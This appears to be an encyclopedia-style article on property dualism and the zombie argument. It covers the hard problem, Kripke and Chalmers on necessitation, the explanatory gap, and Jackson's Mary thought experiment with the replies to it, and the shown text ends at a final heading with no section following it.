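# Property dualism, epiphenomenalism and the philosophical zombie argument

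## Consciousness, physicalism and kinds of possibility

Property dualism is the view in the philosophy of mind that conscious experiences have properties distinct from every physical property, and that the physical facts do not settle which experiences occur. The best-known argument for it uses the philosophical zombie, an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experience at all. Property dualism also raises a problem about causes. If physical events already have sufficient physical causes, experience seems to play no part in causing them. Epiphenomenalists accept that result and hold that physical events cause experiences but experiences have no physical effects. The main rival of property dualism is physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 51.9% of philosophers favoured physicalism, a majority but not the "near-universal position"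 described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on physicalism.

### A burned hand

Suppose a cook puts a hand on a hot stove. Nociceptors, sensory neurons that respond to actual or potential tissue damage, convert the heat into electrical signals and send them to the spinal cord. Some signals cross two synapses in the cord to reach the motor neurons of the arm. The biceps contracts, another neuron inhibits the opposing triceps, and the hand pulls away, typically before the cook feels any pain, according to the textbook chapter *Reflexes*. Other signals travel to the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and then to several regions of the cortex. A moment later, the cook looks at the hand, swears, and tells someone that it hurts.

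An observer with good enough instruments could record all of this and time the signals. One set of nerve fibres conducts at about 15 metres per second and a slower set, the C-fibres, at about 1 metre per second. *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex* explains that this difference is why a single burn usually produces two sensations, a quick prick and then a slower burning. The prick and the burning are what the event is like for the cook, and the instruments, which measure the nerves, do not show them as such.

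Physiologists similarly distinguish nociception, the nervous system's signalling of danger, from pain, which is by definition a conscious experience (Van Strien and Hollmann 2025, *Pain Perception and Modulation*). Either can occur without the other. People can feel pain in a limb they have lost, while patients with a complete spinal cord injury feel nothing in a leg that still pulls back from a harmful stimulus. *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* uses the spinal cord case to argue that reflexes are poor evidence of pain. These cases distinguish pain from reflexes and from activity in the nerves of the limb, but not from brain activity, because the signals never reach the patient's brain, which therefore also differs physically from the cook's. How processed signals become felt pain is still unsettled, as Ukachoke (2026) concedes in *The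 causal efficacy of consciousness* after tracing a similar burn step by step.

Philosophers call the felt side of such an event phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be that being, a phrase that goes back to Thomas Nagel (1974). A single mental state, such as a pain, also counts as phenomenally conscious if having it feels some way to the subject. The burning quality of the cook's pain is a phenomenal property, or quale (plural qualia), which is a property that characterizes an experience by what it is like to have it. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) deliberately uses a definition that assumes little about qualia. It does not require them to be intrinsic to the experience, for instance, and a physicalist can accept that qualia exist and hold that they are physical.

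### The easy problems and the hard problem

People also call a creature conscious when it is awake, can report its own states or attends to something. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers called the tasks of explaining such capacities the "easy problems". His list also includes discriminating between stimuli, integrating information and controlling behaviour deliberately. He expected working out the details to take a century or two, but considered the problems relatively easy because it is clear what a solution would look like. Reportability, for example, is just the capacity to produce reports of internal states, so finding the mechanism that retrieves information about those states and makes it available for speech would explain it.

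The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies any of this. Chalmers draws a contrast with genes. Someone who grants that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, but complains that nobody has explained how DNA is a gene, has misunderstood the word, because being a gene just means doing that job. But if someone grants a full account of how the cook's brain discriminates, integrates and reports the burn, it still seems sensible to ask why the burn hurts. Chalmers applied the same test to Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that neural oscillations at 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness. The oscillations might explain how the brain binds the colour and shape of an object together, but they would not explain why experience accompanies binding, even if the two always occurred together.

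Functionalists deny that "pain" differs from "gene" in this way. They hold that a causal role defines or constitutes a mental state. On a simple version, pain is whatever state is typically caused by tissue damage and in turn causes withdrawal, complaint and efforts to make it stop. Creatures with very different biology could then share the state, as long as something in each of them played that role. If functionalism is right about pain, a complete solution to the easy problems would leave nothing about pain unexplained. Chalmers allowed that experience may turn out to play an important cognitive role. He claimed only that explaining the role would not automatically explain the experience.

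### Physicalism as a claim of necessitation

To state precisely what it means for everything to be physical, philosophers usually start with supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when two things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. David Lewis illustrated the idea with a dot-matrix picture, an example that opens the discussion of supervenience in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001). The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or no dot at each point of a grid. Anyone who copies the dots exactly thereby copies the symmetry.

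Supervenience can also fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must match the original in the arrangement of its colours and shapes, but it can differ in price, because price depends on who painted the canvas, and two canvases with the same arrangement of molecules can have different painters.

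According to physicalism, the physical facts determine all the others, much as the dots in a printed picture determine what it shows. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Physicalism implies that the physical facts necessitate all the others, meaning that any possible world physically identical to ours is identical to it in every other respect, including who is in pain.

Many philosophers think the necessitation claim is too weak to be the whole of physicalism. The set whose only member is Socrates exists in every world in which Socrates does, yet the set and the man are very different things. Likewise, a dualist could accept the necessitation claim but reject physicalism, by holding that experiences are necessarily tied to brain states yet wholly distinct from them. Some physicalists therefore also require a stronger relation, such as mental facts holding in virtue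 of physical facts. This refinement mostly makes no difference to the arguments against physicalism, because they are directed at the necessitation claim. Philosophers widely agree, perhaps with minor qualifications, that physicalism requires at least necessitation.

Philosophers don't agree on how to define "physical". Carl Hempel pointed out that if it means what present physics describes, physicalism is false, because present physics is incomplete. If it means what an ideal future physics would describe, nobody knows what physicalism includes, and experiences might even be among the basic items of that physics. Physicalists usually have in mind a physics broadly like the present one, without basic mental ingredients.

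### God's extra work

The necessitation claim is easier to grasp with an image from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980), in which God creates the world. To make heat, God only has to set molecules in motion, and a fire is hot whether or not anyone is near it. He has to do more only if someone is to feel the motion as heat, because then He must create beings with the right sensation. Pain seems different. Philosophers of the time used the stimulation of C-fibres as their stock example of a physical basis for pain. It seems that God could create the stimulated fibres and still have to make creatures feel the stimulation as pain, when He might have let them feel it as a tickle, as warmth, or not at all.

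Kripke used the image of God creating the world to argue against identifying pain with one type of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* extends the image to the entire physical universe. If God has put every particle in its place and fixed the physical laws, must he do anything more to create consciousness? Physicalists have to answer no, because by their account the experiences are already there. Anyone who answers yes holds that consciousness depends at least partly on something non-physical. The image gives no independent reason for either answer. Kripke thought that his considerations counted heavily against the usual forms of materialism (the older name for physicalism), but he added that the failure of the usual replies did not prove that no reply was available.

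### Ways of knowing and ways things could have been

The heat example depends on keeping two distinctions apart. The first concerns how we know something. A person knows something a priori when the justification does not rest on experience. For example, anyone who understands the words can work out that every brother is a sibling. That heat is molecular motion is known a posteriori, because it took observation and experiment to find out. The second distinction, between what is necessary and what could have been otherwise, concerns the facts themselves, whatever anyone knows about them.

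Philosophers traditionally assumed that the necessary truths are exactly the a priori ones. Kripke argued that some necessary truths are not a priori. If heat is molecular motion, then no possible situation contains one without the other, even though nobody could have discovered this by reflection. According to Kripke, people who think they can imagine molecular motion without heat are imagining molecular motion that doesn't produce the usual sensation in anyone. That situation is possible, but it is one in which there is heat and nobody feels it. Many physicalists have since hoped to treat consciousness in the same way, as something that physical facts necessitate but that no one could deduce from them.

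Philosophers distinguish natural from metaphysical possibility. Something is naturally possible if the laws of nature in our world allow it. Metaphysical possibility is possibility in the widest objective sense, not restricted by our laws. Two perfect spheres with the same volume but different surface areas are impossible in both senses. Under the Wiedemann-Franz law, a metal's electrical conductivity varies together with its thermal conductivity, so it is naturally impossible for two metals to differ in only one of these. It is still metaphysically possible if the law could have been different, as is commonly assumed. But some philosophers hold that a property could not have obeyed laws other than its own. If they are right, it would be metaphysically impossible too.

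The difference matters because nearly everyone, including followers of Descartes, agrees that under our laws of nature a physical duplicate of the burned cook would be in pain. Dualists explain this by psychophysical laws, which are laws of nature that connect physical states with experiences. They can therefore agree with physicalists that the laws of nature rule out zombies. The two sides disagree about whether zombies are metaphysically possible, that is, whether a world could have had our physics without the experiences.

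### Causal closure

One reason many philosophers accept physicalism despite Kripke's image is the principle of causal closure, which holds that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. When the cook then plunges the hand into cold water, muscles contract because motor neurons fire, and those neurons fire because of earlier activity in the brain. If closure holds, someone who traced this sequence backwards would never reach a point where physical causes were not enough and an immaterial mind had to intervene.

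Knowing only the machines of the seventeenth century, Descartes thought that no mechanism could use language creatively or respond sensibly to arbitrary situations, and he concluded that human behaviour needs an immaterial mind. Confidence in closure grew in the nineteenth century, when scientists began to extend physical explanation to the nervous system. Closure makes it hard to say what difference a non-physical cause would make, and both physicalists and epiphenomenalists build on that difficulty. But closure does not by itself rule out non-physical properties, or even a second, non-physical cause alongside the physical one.

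### From an epistemic gap to an ontological gap

The best-known arguments against physicalism start from what people can know or understand and end with a conclusion about what exists. Let P be the complete microphysical truth about the world, and let Q be some truth about experience, for example that the cook's hand hurts. Chalmers describes two ways in which P might fail to secure Q. There is an epistemic gap if nobody could know a priori that if P is true, then Q is true. There is an ontological gap if P could have been true without Q, so that P does not necessitate Q. The arguments then share a simple form:

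1. There is an epistemic gap between physical truths and truths about experience.
2. If there is such an epistemic gap, there is an ontological gap, and physicalism is false.
3. Therefore physicalism is false.

Some arguments for the first premise start from the limits of physical explanation. Others depend on what a perfect reasoner who knew every physical fact could deduce about experience, or on whether one can coherently conceive of P without Q. Each argument requires its own version of the second premise.

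A physicalist can reject either premise. A priori physicalists, whom Chalmers calls type A, reject the first. They hold that someone who properly understood all the functions the cook's brain performs would have nothing left to find out about the pain, and that any apparent gap is due to confusion or lack of imagination. Chalmers also lists philosophers who accept that the gap is deep now but expect it to close as understanding improves.

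A posteriori physicalists, or type B, accept that the epistemic gap will never close and reject the second premise. C. D. Broad's *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925) already contains elements of the main arguments but, as Chalmers remarks, Broad never considered the possibility of an epistemic gap without an ontological one. Kripke's treatment of heat suggested how this could be, because it gave philosophers a clear case of a necessary truth that no one could know a priori. Kripke himself did not think that the case carried over to pain. Heat can exist while nobody feels it, so people can be mistaken about what they have imagined. Pain cannot exist unfelt, so a type B physicalist needs another explanation of why the brain state and the pain seem separable.

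## What property dualism claims

Anyone who accepts both premises of that argument still has to say what experience is. Property dualists answer that phenomenal properties are distinct from all physical properties and that the physical facts do not necessitate them. The same thing can have both kinds of property, so the cook's brain might have a certain mass and also be in pain.

The claim about necessitation is stronger than the claim about distinctness. If the painfulness of the burn were a physical property, any world with that property would contain pain, so whatever the physical facts fail to necessitate cannot be physical. But one property can necessitate another that is distinct from it. Being scarlet and being red are different properties, since a brick can be red without being scarlet, yet anything scarlet must be red. Similarly, a philosopher can hold that pain is distinct from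 every property of neurons and still be a physicalist.

Some philosophers use the label more loosely. Vintiadis, in the textbook chapter *Property Dualism*, notes that people sometimes associate it with non-reductive physicalism, which accepts distinct mental properties but holds that physical properties necessitate them. Zimmerman (2005), in *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*, defines property dualism as the thesis that mental properties differ significantly from physical ones in some way, a view many physicalists could accept.

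### One brain state, several answers

Let N be the complete physical state of the cook's brain when the burn hurts, plus as much of the body, the surroundings and the physical laws as anyone thinks relevant. If N occurs in another possible world, must pain occur there too?

Identity theorists say yes, because they hold that the pain is identical to N. In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), J. J. C. Smart argued that a sensation is a brain process in the same sense that lightning is an electrical discharge. He called such identities contingent, but since Kripke most identity theorists have treated them as necessary, so that N could not occur without pain.

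Smart saw that even if hurting is a brain event, that event could still have an irreducibly psychical property, its painfulness, by which the cook recognizes it. He considered this the strongest objection he faced, and he tried to show that only the vocabulary differs. On his account, a cook who says "it hurts" means roughly that something is going on like what goes on when skin is damaged, which leaves open whether that something is physical. Similarly, a speaker who has never heard of doctors can truly report a doctor's presence by saying "someone is in the room", and the someone and the doctor are the same person. Smart was unsure of this answer because it requires that people can report that two experiences are alike without being able to say in what respect.

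Non-reductive physicalists also say yes, but for another reason. They hold that pain is distinct from N because an octopus with a very different nervous system might also feel pain. But N plays the causal role of pain, and on their view nothing more is needed for pain to occur. Weir (2024), in *Property Dualism Implies Substance Dualism*, counts functionalism as a view of this kind, along with Donald Davidson's anomalous monism, which holds that every mental event is a physical event although no strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions. Such views may involve a dualism of concepts, but not of what exists.

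Property dualists hold that in our world a physical state N always brings pain with it because a psychophysical law connects the two. They think that in a world with the same physics but without that law, N could occur and nobody would feel anything.

Substance dualists agree, but also make a claim about what has the pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Descartes believed in two kinds of substance: matter, which is essentially extended in space, and mind, which essentially thinks. On his view, the pain belongs to the cook's mind, not to the brain. N could then occur without a mind to affect, and a mind could exist without a brain.

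The definition by necessitation excludes the dualist mentioned earlier, who thinks that experiences are wholly distinct from brain states but necessarily tied to them. Yet pain is as much an addition to N on this view as on any other dualist's. Weir instead defines dualism as the claim that some mental things are something over and above the physical. This includes the excluded view, but philosophers disagree about what "over and above" means. The definition by necessitation is clearer, and the zombie argument is an argument against necessitation.

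### Broad's emergentism

C. D. Broad developed an earlier version of the view in 1925, in opposition to what he called pure mechanism. In the chapter *Mechanism & Its Alternatives*, Broad describes the ideal of mechanism as a material world made of one kind of stuff with one intrinsic quality, such as mass or charge. Its particles change only their relative positions, and one basic law governs how they affect each other. Everything else in the material world could be calculated from this.

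Broad thought the world might not fit the mechanistic ideal, because new types of law might appear at certain levels of organization. He warned that people who took the ideal too seriously would ignore or distort the evidence for such laws. He called them trans-ordinal because they connect the properties of a whole with properties at the level below. No amount of knowledge about the lower level would reveal them in advance. In his example, a "mathematical archangel" who knew everything about the microscopic structure of ammonia still could not deduce how it smells.

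Broad believed that life, too, needed a non-mechanical explanation, and biologists have since explained growth and reproduction without one. A physicalist might expect consciousness to be explained mechanically as well, but Chalmers points out that Broad treated the two cases differently. For Broad, being alive meant behaving in certain ways, so the only question was whether mechanisms could produce the behaviour. A smell is not a way of behaving, so even a complete explanation of behaviour could leave it unexplained.

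### Chalmers's naturalistic dualism

Chalmers calls his version naturalistic dualism. Physicists treat features such as mass, charge and spacetime as fundamental, meaning that they do not explain them by anything more basic. Chalmers proposes adding experience to the list, or some simpler property that gives rise to it. New fundamental properties need new fundamental laws, which here would state what experience accompanies each kind of physical state. In *Naturalistic dualism*, he writes that these laws would supplement physical theory and provide the explanations in a theory of consciousness. They would explain the cook's pain much as Newton's law of gravitation explains a falling apple, by showing that the case follows from a general law that nothing more basic explains.

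Psychophysical laws make zombies naturally impossible. But these laws are not part of P, the complete physical truth about the world, so if P could have been true without them, zombies are metaphysically possible. In Kripke's image, after God fixed the physical facts, he still had to lay down the psychophysical laws.

A naturalistic dualist who accepts causal closure expects the same results as a physicalist from every brain scan and every examination of a patient. The view is naturalistic because it requires no exceptions to physics, and scientists could look for the laws linking brain states to experiences by correlating brain states with what people report.

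### Six positions

Broad ended his book with a list of seventeen views about mind and matter. Chalmers sorted such views into six types, labelled A to F. He rejects A, B and C and gives some credence to D, E and F, so his classification is not neutral.

| Type | Usual name | Are zombies possible? | Does experience have physical effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A priori physicalism | No, and on reflection not even conceivable | Yes, since experience is nothing beyond functions that have effects |
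| B | A posteriori physicalism | No, although conceivable | Yes, those of the physical states that constitute it |
| C | Physicalism with a gap that will close | No; they seem conceivable now, but a perfect reasoner would rule them out | Yes, as a physical process |
| D | Interactionism | Yes | Yes, and causal closure is false |
| E | Epiphenomenalism | Yes | No |
| F | Russellian monism | Depends on what counts as physical | Yes, since it belongs to the intrinsic nature of matter |

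Types D and E are the two main forms of property dualism, though a substance dualist can hold either. An emergentist can also hold either, depending on whether the new properties affect the particles. Type F is harder to classify. Its supporters hold that physics describes only what matter does, and that experience, or something that constitutes it, is what matter is in itself. Chalmers finds this view the most appealing of the six in some ways, but admits that the appeal is largely aesthetic.

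Some dualists accept closure but still hold that experience has effects. They may say, for example, that the cook's pain and the cook's neurons are each enough to cause the cry. Chalmers calls this view type O, for overdetermination, and doesn't include it among his six views.

### Smart's nomological danglers

Smart rejected dualism mainly because it lacked simplicity. He thought science was on the way to explaining everything about organisms in physical terms, and found it "frankly unbelievable" that sensations should be the only exception. He called nonphysical sensations "nomological danglers", a phrase from the philosopher Herbert Feigl, because they would need special laws of their own to connect them to the rest of nature.

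The laws also struck him as odd. He expected physicists to find new basic laws, as they had for electricity and magnetism, but he expected them to relate simple things such as particles. A law for the cook's pain would relate a sensation to an arrangement of perhaps billions of neurons.

Smart also argued that no experiment could decide between materialism and epiphenomenalism. He compared the epiphenomenalist to Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God created the earth around 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. Gosse's theory fits any possible evidence, but it leaves millions of facts unexplained, such as why pterodactyl bones have the shape they do. Smart found irreducible psychophysical laws equally implausible.

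Smart himself said that simplicity settles the matter provided that no good philosophical argument forces us to accept dualism. Dualists think they have such arguments. Smart said he would suspect a catch in any argument that seemed to force dualism on us, but this doesn't tell us which premise is faulty.

Chalmers adds that type B physicalism is less parsimonious than it seems, since its defenders grant that nobody could deduce the link between N and pain from P. By contrast, he argues, someone who knew all the physical facts could deduce that water is H2O. Elsewhere in science, a principle that nobody can derive from anything more basic counts as a fundamental law. Chalmers writes that calling such a principle an identity is "more akin to theft than to honest toil". The comparison comes from Bertrand Russell. Smart (2006) turned it against the other side in *Ockhamist Comments on Strawson*,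 where he complained of a similar theft in Galen Strawson's proposal to make "experience" a primitive term of physics.

Type B physicalists accept one kind of property and dualists accept two, but both have to accept a link between N and pain that nothing explains. Some type B physicalists reply that identities never need explaining. Only type A physicalists avoid the link, but they have to show that an account of what the cook's brain does leaves nothing out. Smart's complaint about complicated laws is harder for dualists to answer. Chalmers hopes that science will find simple principles behind the correlations, but until it does, dualists are adding laws to physics whose number and form nobody knows.

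### From properties to souls

Many property dualists hold that a person's pain belongs to an ordinary physical thing, usually the brain, and think souls don't deserve serious discussion. Several philosophers have argued that this combination is unstable.

Dean Zimmerman's 2010 argument starts from the fact that a brain has no sharp boundary. Millions of slightly different collections of atoms have an equal claim to be the cook's brain, and ordinary language is too vague to single one out. A law of nature, however, must specify exactly which object is in pain. Babaei (2026), in *From the Vagueness of Material Objects to Emergent Substance Dualism*, sets out the resulting dilemma. If the law assigns pain to every candidate, millions of subjects feel the burn at once. If it assigns pain to only one, the subject is a precisely bounded object that nobody has identified, and it would be an astonishing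 coincidence if the object picked out by the law matched our vague word "brain". Because a soul without parts has no vague boundary, Zimmerman prefers emergent substance dualism, which Spackman (2013) defines as the view that mental substances come into existence when physical systems become complex enough.

Penelope Mackie replies that one precise part of the brain could have the pain in its own right, while the whole brain has it derivatively, much as a car is dented because its door is. Babaei objects that "I" would then refer to something that feels only derivatively. But Zimmerman has a similar problem, because each of the millions of candidates should produce its own soul. He answers that together they produce just one. If psychophysical laws can do that, it is hard to see why they couldn't pick out one physical object instead. As Weir says, the argument works only to the extent that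 an undiscovered, sharply bounded physical object is less believable than a soul.

Schneider (2009), in *Why Property Dualists Must Reject Physicalism About Substance*, asks what makes the bearer of pain physical. If a thing is just a bundle of its properties, as one theory holds, then a bundle that includes irreducible painfulness is at best partly physical. On the main rival theory, a thing also has a bare substratum that holds its properties together. But this substratum has no physical character apart from the properties it supports, so it cannot make the whole thing physical. Schneider adds that, by the dualist's own account, zombies have brains but no minds, and that minds and brains must therefore be different things.

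That last step is doubtful. A cold stove is not a hot stove, and heating it takes extra work, but heating it doesn't create a second object in the same place. A property dualist can likewise say that a brain with a mind is a brain in a certain condition. Schneider anticipates this reply and finds it strange that such fundamental properties should be mere accidents of the brain, with "lofty credentials, but no office". But a property can be fundamental without determining what kind of thing has it. A particle's position is about as basic as physical properties get, and the particle remains the same kind of thing when it moves.

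Weir has a more direct argument, which uses the property dualist's own reasoning. A ghost world, the reverse of a zombie world, contains all our experiences and nothing physical. It seems as conceivable as a zombie world, so anyone who infers that zombies are possible should infer that ghosts are too. The cook's experiences could then exist without any brain. Descartes defined a substance as something that can exist by itself, so there would be a non-physical substance. A property dualist might object that we cannot tell whether this very pain could exist without a brain, or only a pain exactly like it. Weir answers that the same doubt would undermine the zombie argument, because we could not tell whether these very brain processes could occur without pain.

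Moran, reviewing Weir's book *The Mind Body Problem and Metaphysics*, accepts much of this but finds a missing step. The possibility of a ghost world shows that there could be a non-physical substance. To show that the cook has one, Weir also needs the principle that if some properties make up a complete thing in one world, they make up a thing of their own wherever they occur. A property dualist can deny this principle and say that in our world there is only the cook, who has both kinds of property.

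Even if the dualist loses this argument, their position may not be much weaker. Dualists usually stop at properties because they think a soul could not interact with a body, but Weir notes that Chalmers and Jaegwon Kim both acknowledge that non-physical properties raise the same problem. Lycan (2012) argues that substance dualism is no less plausible than property dualism and has two advantages over it. Accepting souls would change the dualist's account of what feels the burn, but it would give physicalists no reason to think that N must bring pain with it.

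## The explanatory gap and the knowledge argument

Two of the main arguments for property dualism can be made without zombies. The explanatory gap argument starts from the limits of physical explanation, and the knowledge argument starts from what someone could learn by studying every physical fact.

### The explanatory argument

Chalmers turns the hard problem into an argument against physicalism:

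1. Physical accounts explain only structure and function.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain experience.
3. Therefore no physical account can explain experience.

Structure here means arrangement in space and time, and function means a causal role in producing behaviour.

These three lines concern only explanation. To conclude that experience is not physical, Chalmers needs the further premise that whatever physical accounts cannot explain is not physical. A type B physicalist can reject that premise, while a type A physicalist already rejects line 2.

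### Levine's explanatory gap

In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), the philosopher Joseph Levine named the explanatory gap but refused to draw a dualist conclusion from it. He started from Kripke's comparison of heat with pain. Before people knew what heat was, they knew it by its effects. It felt warm, expanded the mercury in thermometers and made some gases rise. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules do all this, which leaves nothing about heat to explain.

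The firing of C-fibres similarly explains how an injury leads to avoidance. But our concept of pain also includes how it feels, and Levine could find nothing about C-fibres that fits this feeling better than another. In his view, functionalists face the same problem, because identifying pain with a functional state leaves open why the state with pain's causal role feels the way it does.

Physics also has unexplained facts. As far as Levine knew, no deeper law yields the value of the gravitational constant, and this troubles nobody. He admitted that without a theory of what makes something intelligible, he could not fully say why the link between C-fibres and pain is different. His partial answer was that consciousness appears only in highly organized systems, and brute facts would be odd at that level. Smart had much the same complaint about psychophysical laws, but Levine directs it at physicalists.

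The gap also makes it hard to know which identity is true. Suppose we met aliens who behaved as if they were in pain but had hydraulic nervous systems, with valves that open when our C-fibres would fire. The aliens feel no pain if pain is C-fibre firing, but they do if pain is either C-fibre firing or the opening of those valves. Levine could see no evidence that would decide between these hypotheses, because we cannot work out from what we know about C-fibres which of their properties matter to the feeling. Sydney Shoemaker proposed a test based on which state explains the effects of pain in humans, but Levine replied that this assumes the point in dispute, that the causal role of pain explains its feel.

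Levine nevertheless held that none of this shows materialism is false. What people can imagine or understand does not settle what is possible, so a materialist can "just stand pat" and insist that pain is C-fibre firing. But he weakened this position by also writing that materialism, as he understood it, requires every higher-level phenomenon to have a physical mechanism that makes it intelligible. If pain has no such mechanism, materialism in his sense is false. He can avoid that result only if the mechanism exists and we have failed to grasp it, or if materialism requires less than he said. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, his later work has moved towards strong emergentism.

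One can infer from the gap that physics leaves something out without becoming a property dualist. DeBrota and List (2026) suggest in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* that what physics omits may be first-personal facts. List's example is the fact that "I am seeing a beige computer screen", which holds from his perspective but not from the reader's, and which differs from the impersonal fact that Christian List is seeing one. If such facts exist, adding phenomenal properties to an impersonal description of the world would still leave them out.

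### Could future science close the gap?

Type C physicalists agree that nobody can now explain why the burn hurts, but think an explanation exists. Chalmers collects several versions of this reply. Nagel compared us to the pre-Socratic philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy, and suggested that a conceptual revolution might let us understand how experience could be physical. Patricia Churchland thinks our failure to imagine this is a psychological limitation that scientific progress will overcome. Robert Van Gulick objects that conceivability arguments beg the question, since zombies will stop being conceivable once we have a good explanation of consciousness. Colin McGinn thinks there is a solution, but that human minds may be unable to find it.

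On these views, the truth about the cook's pain is like a theorem that nobody has yet proved. It follows from the physical truths, but the reasoning is too hard for us, or we still lack some of the premises. Chalmers answers that new premises of the same kind would not help:

1. Physical descriptions characterize the world by its structure and dynamics.
2. Truths about structure and dynamics entail only more truths of that kind.
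3. Truths about experience are not of that kind.

Physicists describe a particle by its position in space and time and by properties such as mass and charge. They define these properties by a mathematical range of values and by the difference each value makes to what happens next. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and new laws of change, but not a different sort of description. Chalmers doubts that a future theory would introduce one, because physicists postulate new properties to explain physical phenomena, which they already describe in terms of structure and dynamics. If he is right, we would know the general form of an ideal physics, which partly answers Hempel's worry that nobody knows what it will contain.

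The second step allows for surprises, such as the emergence of chemistry from physics and biology from chemistry, but what emerges is always a more complex arrangement or pattern of behaviour. A physicalist might argue that physics can explain how the brain represents damage to the hand, and that this representation explains the pain. Chalmers replies that "represent" has two senses. In one sense, a system represents damage simply by responding to it appropriately. Physics can explain such responses, but they do not explain pain. In the other sense, a system represents damage by having an experience as of damage. That would explain the pain, but physics has not explained this kind of representation.

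A physicalist could respond to the third step by pointing out that experiences have structure too, since some colours look more alike than others. Chalmers considers this a different kind of structure, because the similarities hold between specific qualities of experience, and someone could know a matching abstract pattern without knowing those qualities.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which largely repeats the second premise of the explanatory argument. A type A physicalist who thinks pain is a matter of function will reject both. Chalmers's answer is more effective against people who want to wait and see, because they then have to say what they are waiting for. They could expect to discover that pain is functional, which would make them type A physicalists. They could expect physics to describe matter's intrinsic nature as well as its structure. Chalmers grants that such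 a physics might entail truths about experience, but he classifies this view as Russellian monism. If they expect neither, they have to become type B physicalists and give up on deducing pain from physical truths.

### Mary

Frank Jackson published the knowledge argument in 1982. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned about the world from a black-and-white television. She specializes in the neurophysiology of vision and knows every physical fact about it, including which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina and how this leads people to say "The sky is blue." Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red, and he concluded that her physical knowledge had left something out.

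Mary has a partial real-life counterpart in Knut Nordby, a Norwegian sensory biologist who studied the physiology of colour vision but lacked the retinal cones needed for it.

Broad had already made a similar point with his archangel, who knows the structure of ammonia but not its smell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains why Mary's case works better. The discussion stalls if a physicalist insists that the archangel could work out the smell, but a physicalist who insists that Mary already knew what red looks like has to explain why she seems to learn it when she leaves the room.

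Jackson wrote of "physical information", and Terence Horgan pointed out that this could mean either a kind of knowledge or a kind of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* separates the two in a longer version of the argument:

1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision.
2. So she knows all the physical facts about it.
3. There is some knowledge of facts about human colour vision that she lacks.
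4. So there are facts about human colour vision that she does not know.
5. So some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

The conclusion follows from lines 2 and 4, so a physicalist has to find a mistake before then.

A few physicalists deny that line 2 follows from line 1. Horgan, for example, counts facts about experience as high-level physical facts and objects that we cannot simply assume Mary learned them from lectures on physics and chemistry. Chalmers responds by using "physical" only for microphysical truths. It is hard to deny that Mary could learn those in her room, but the dualist then needs a further argument to show that they do not necessitate the truth about what red looks like.

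### Does she learn anything?

Daniel Dennett denies line 3. He thinks we underestimate what someone who knew all the physical facts could do. Suppose that, on Mary's release, people hand her a blue banana to trick her into thinking that this is what yellow looks like. She could examine her own brain with a scanner, notice that it is in the state other people's brains are in when they see blue, and recognize the trick.

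Dennett is right that nobody can imagine knowing so much, but his example does not show that Mary learns nothing. She uses the scanner while she is looking at the banana, so she learns from it only which name to give an experience she is already having. To show that line 3 is false, Dennett would have to show that she could have worked out, while still in the room, what blue would look like to her. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that other philosophers doubt that our intuition about Mary comes from underestimating her knowledge.

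### Abilities and acquaintance

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow agree that Mary gains something but deny that it is knowledge of a fact. On their view, knowing what seeing red is like consists of the abilities to remember, imagine and recognize the experience. Similarly, someone who has memorized every traffic rule may still be unable to drive, and no further rule would help. If Mary gains only abilities, line 3 is false, because it concerns knowledge of facts.

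Brian Loar objected that people can use this knowledge in reasoning. Mary can reason that if seeing red is like this, then it is not like that. She seems to have learned something that, unlike an ability, can be true or false and can serve as a premise. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson have also questioned whether knowing how to do something is so different from knowing that something is the case.

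Earl Conee proposed instead that Mary becomes acquainted with the experience. A person can read everything about a city and still not be acquainted with it until they go there. This reply rejects line 3 for a similar reason, since becoming acquainted with something is not learning another fact about it. But as the Internet Encyclopedia explains, "acquaintance" is ambiguous. If it just means having the experience, everyone agrees that Mary becomes acquainted with red, but this doesn't explain what she learns. If it means a kind of knowledge, Conee has to show that this knowledge includes no facts. Brie Gertler adds that people can get to know most physical things by description, and that Conee does not explain why experiences should be different. A dualist can say it is because experiences are not physical.

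Martine Nida-Rümelin devised a case that challenges both replies. Marianna also grows up without colour. She then moves to a place with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but nothing there shows her what colour the sky or a banana is. She sees a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide and wonders which one matches the way a cloudless sky looks to most people. She might wrongly guess the red one. She is now acquainted with all four colours and can recognize and imagine them, yet she still has something to learn about other people's experiences. A defender of the ability view could say that Marianna knew all along that the sky looks blue to people and is only learning which of her new abilities goes with the word "blue", but which ability goes with the word seems to be a fact too.

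Most philosophers find neither reply persuasive. *Mary and Propositional Knowledge* calls such approaches fairly marginal in the debate and quotes the Stanford Encyclopedia's explanation that many philosophers find it hard to deny that Mary gains factual knowledge.

### An old fact in a new way

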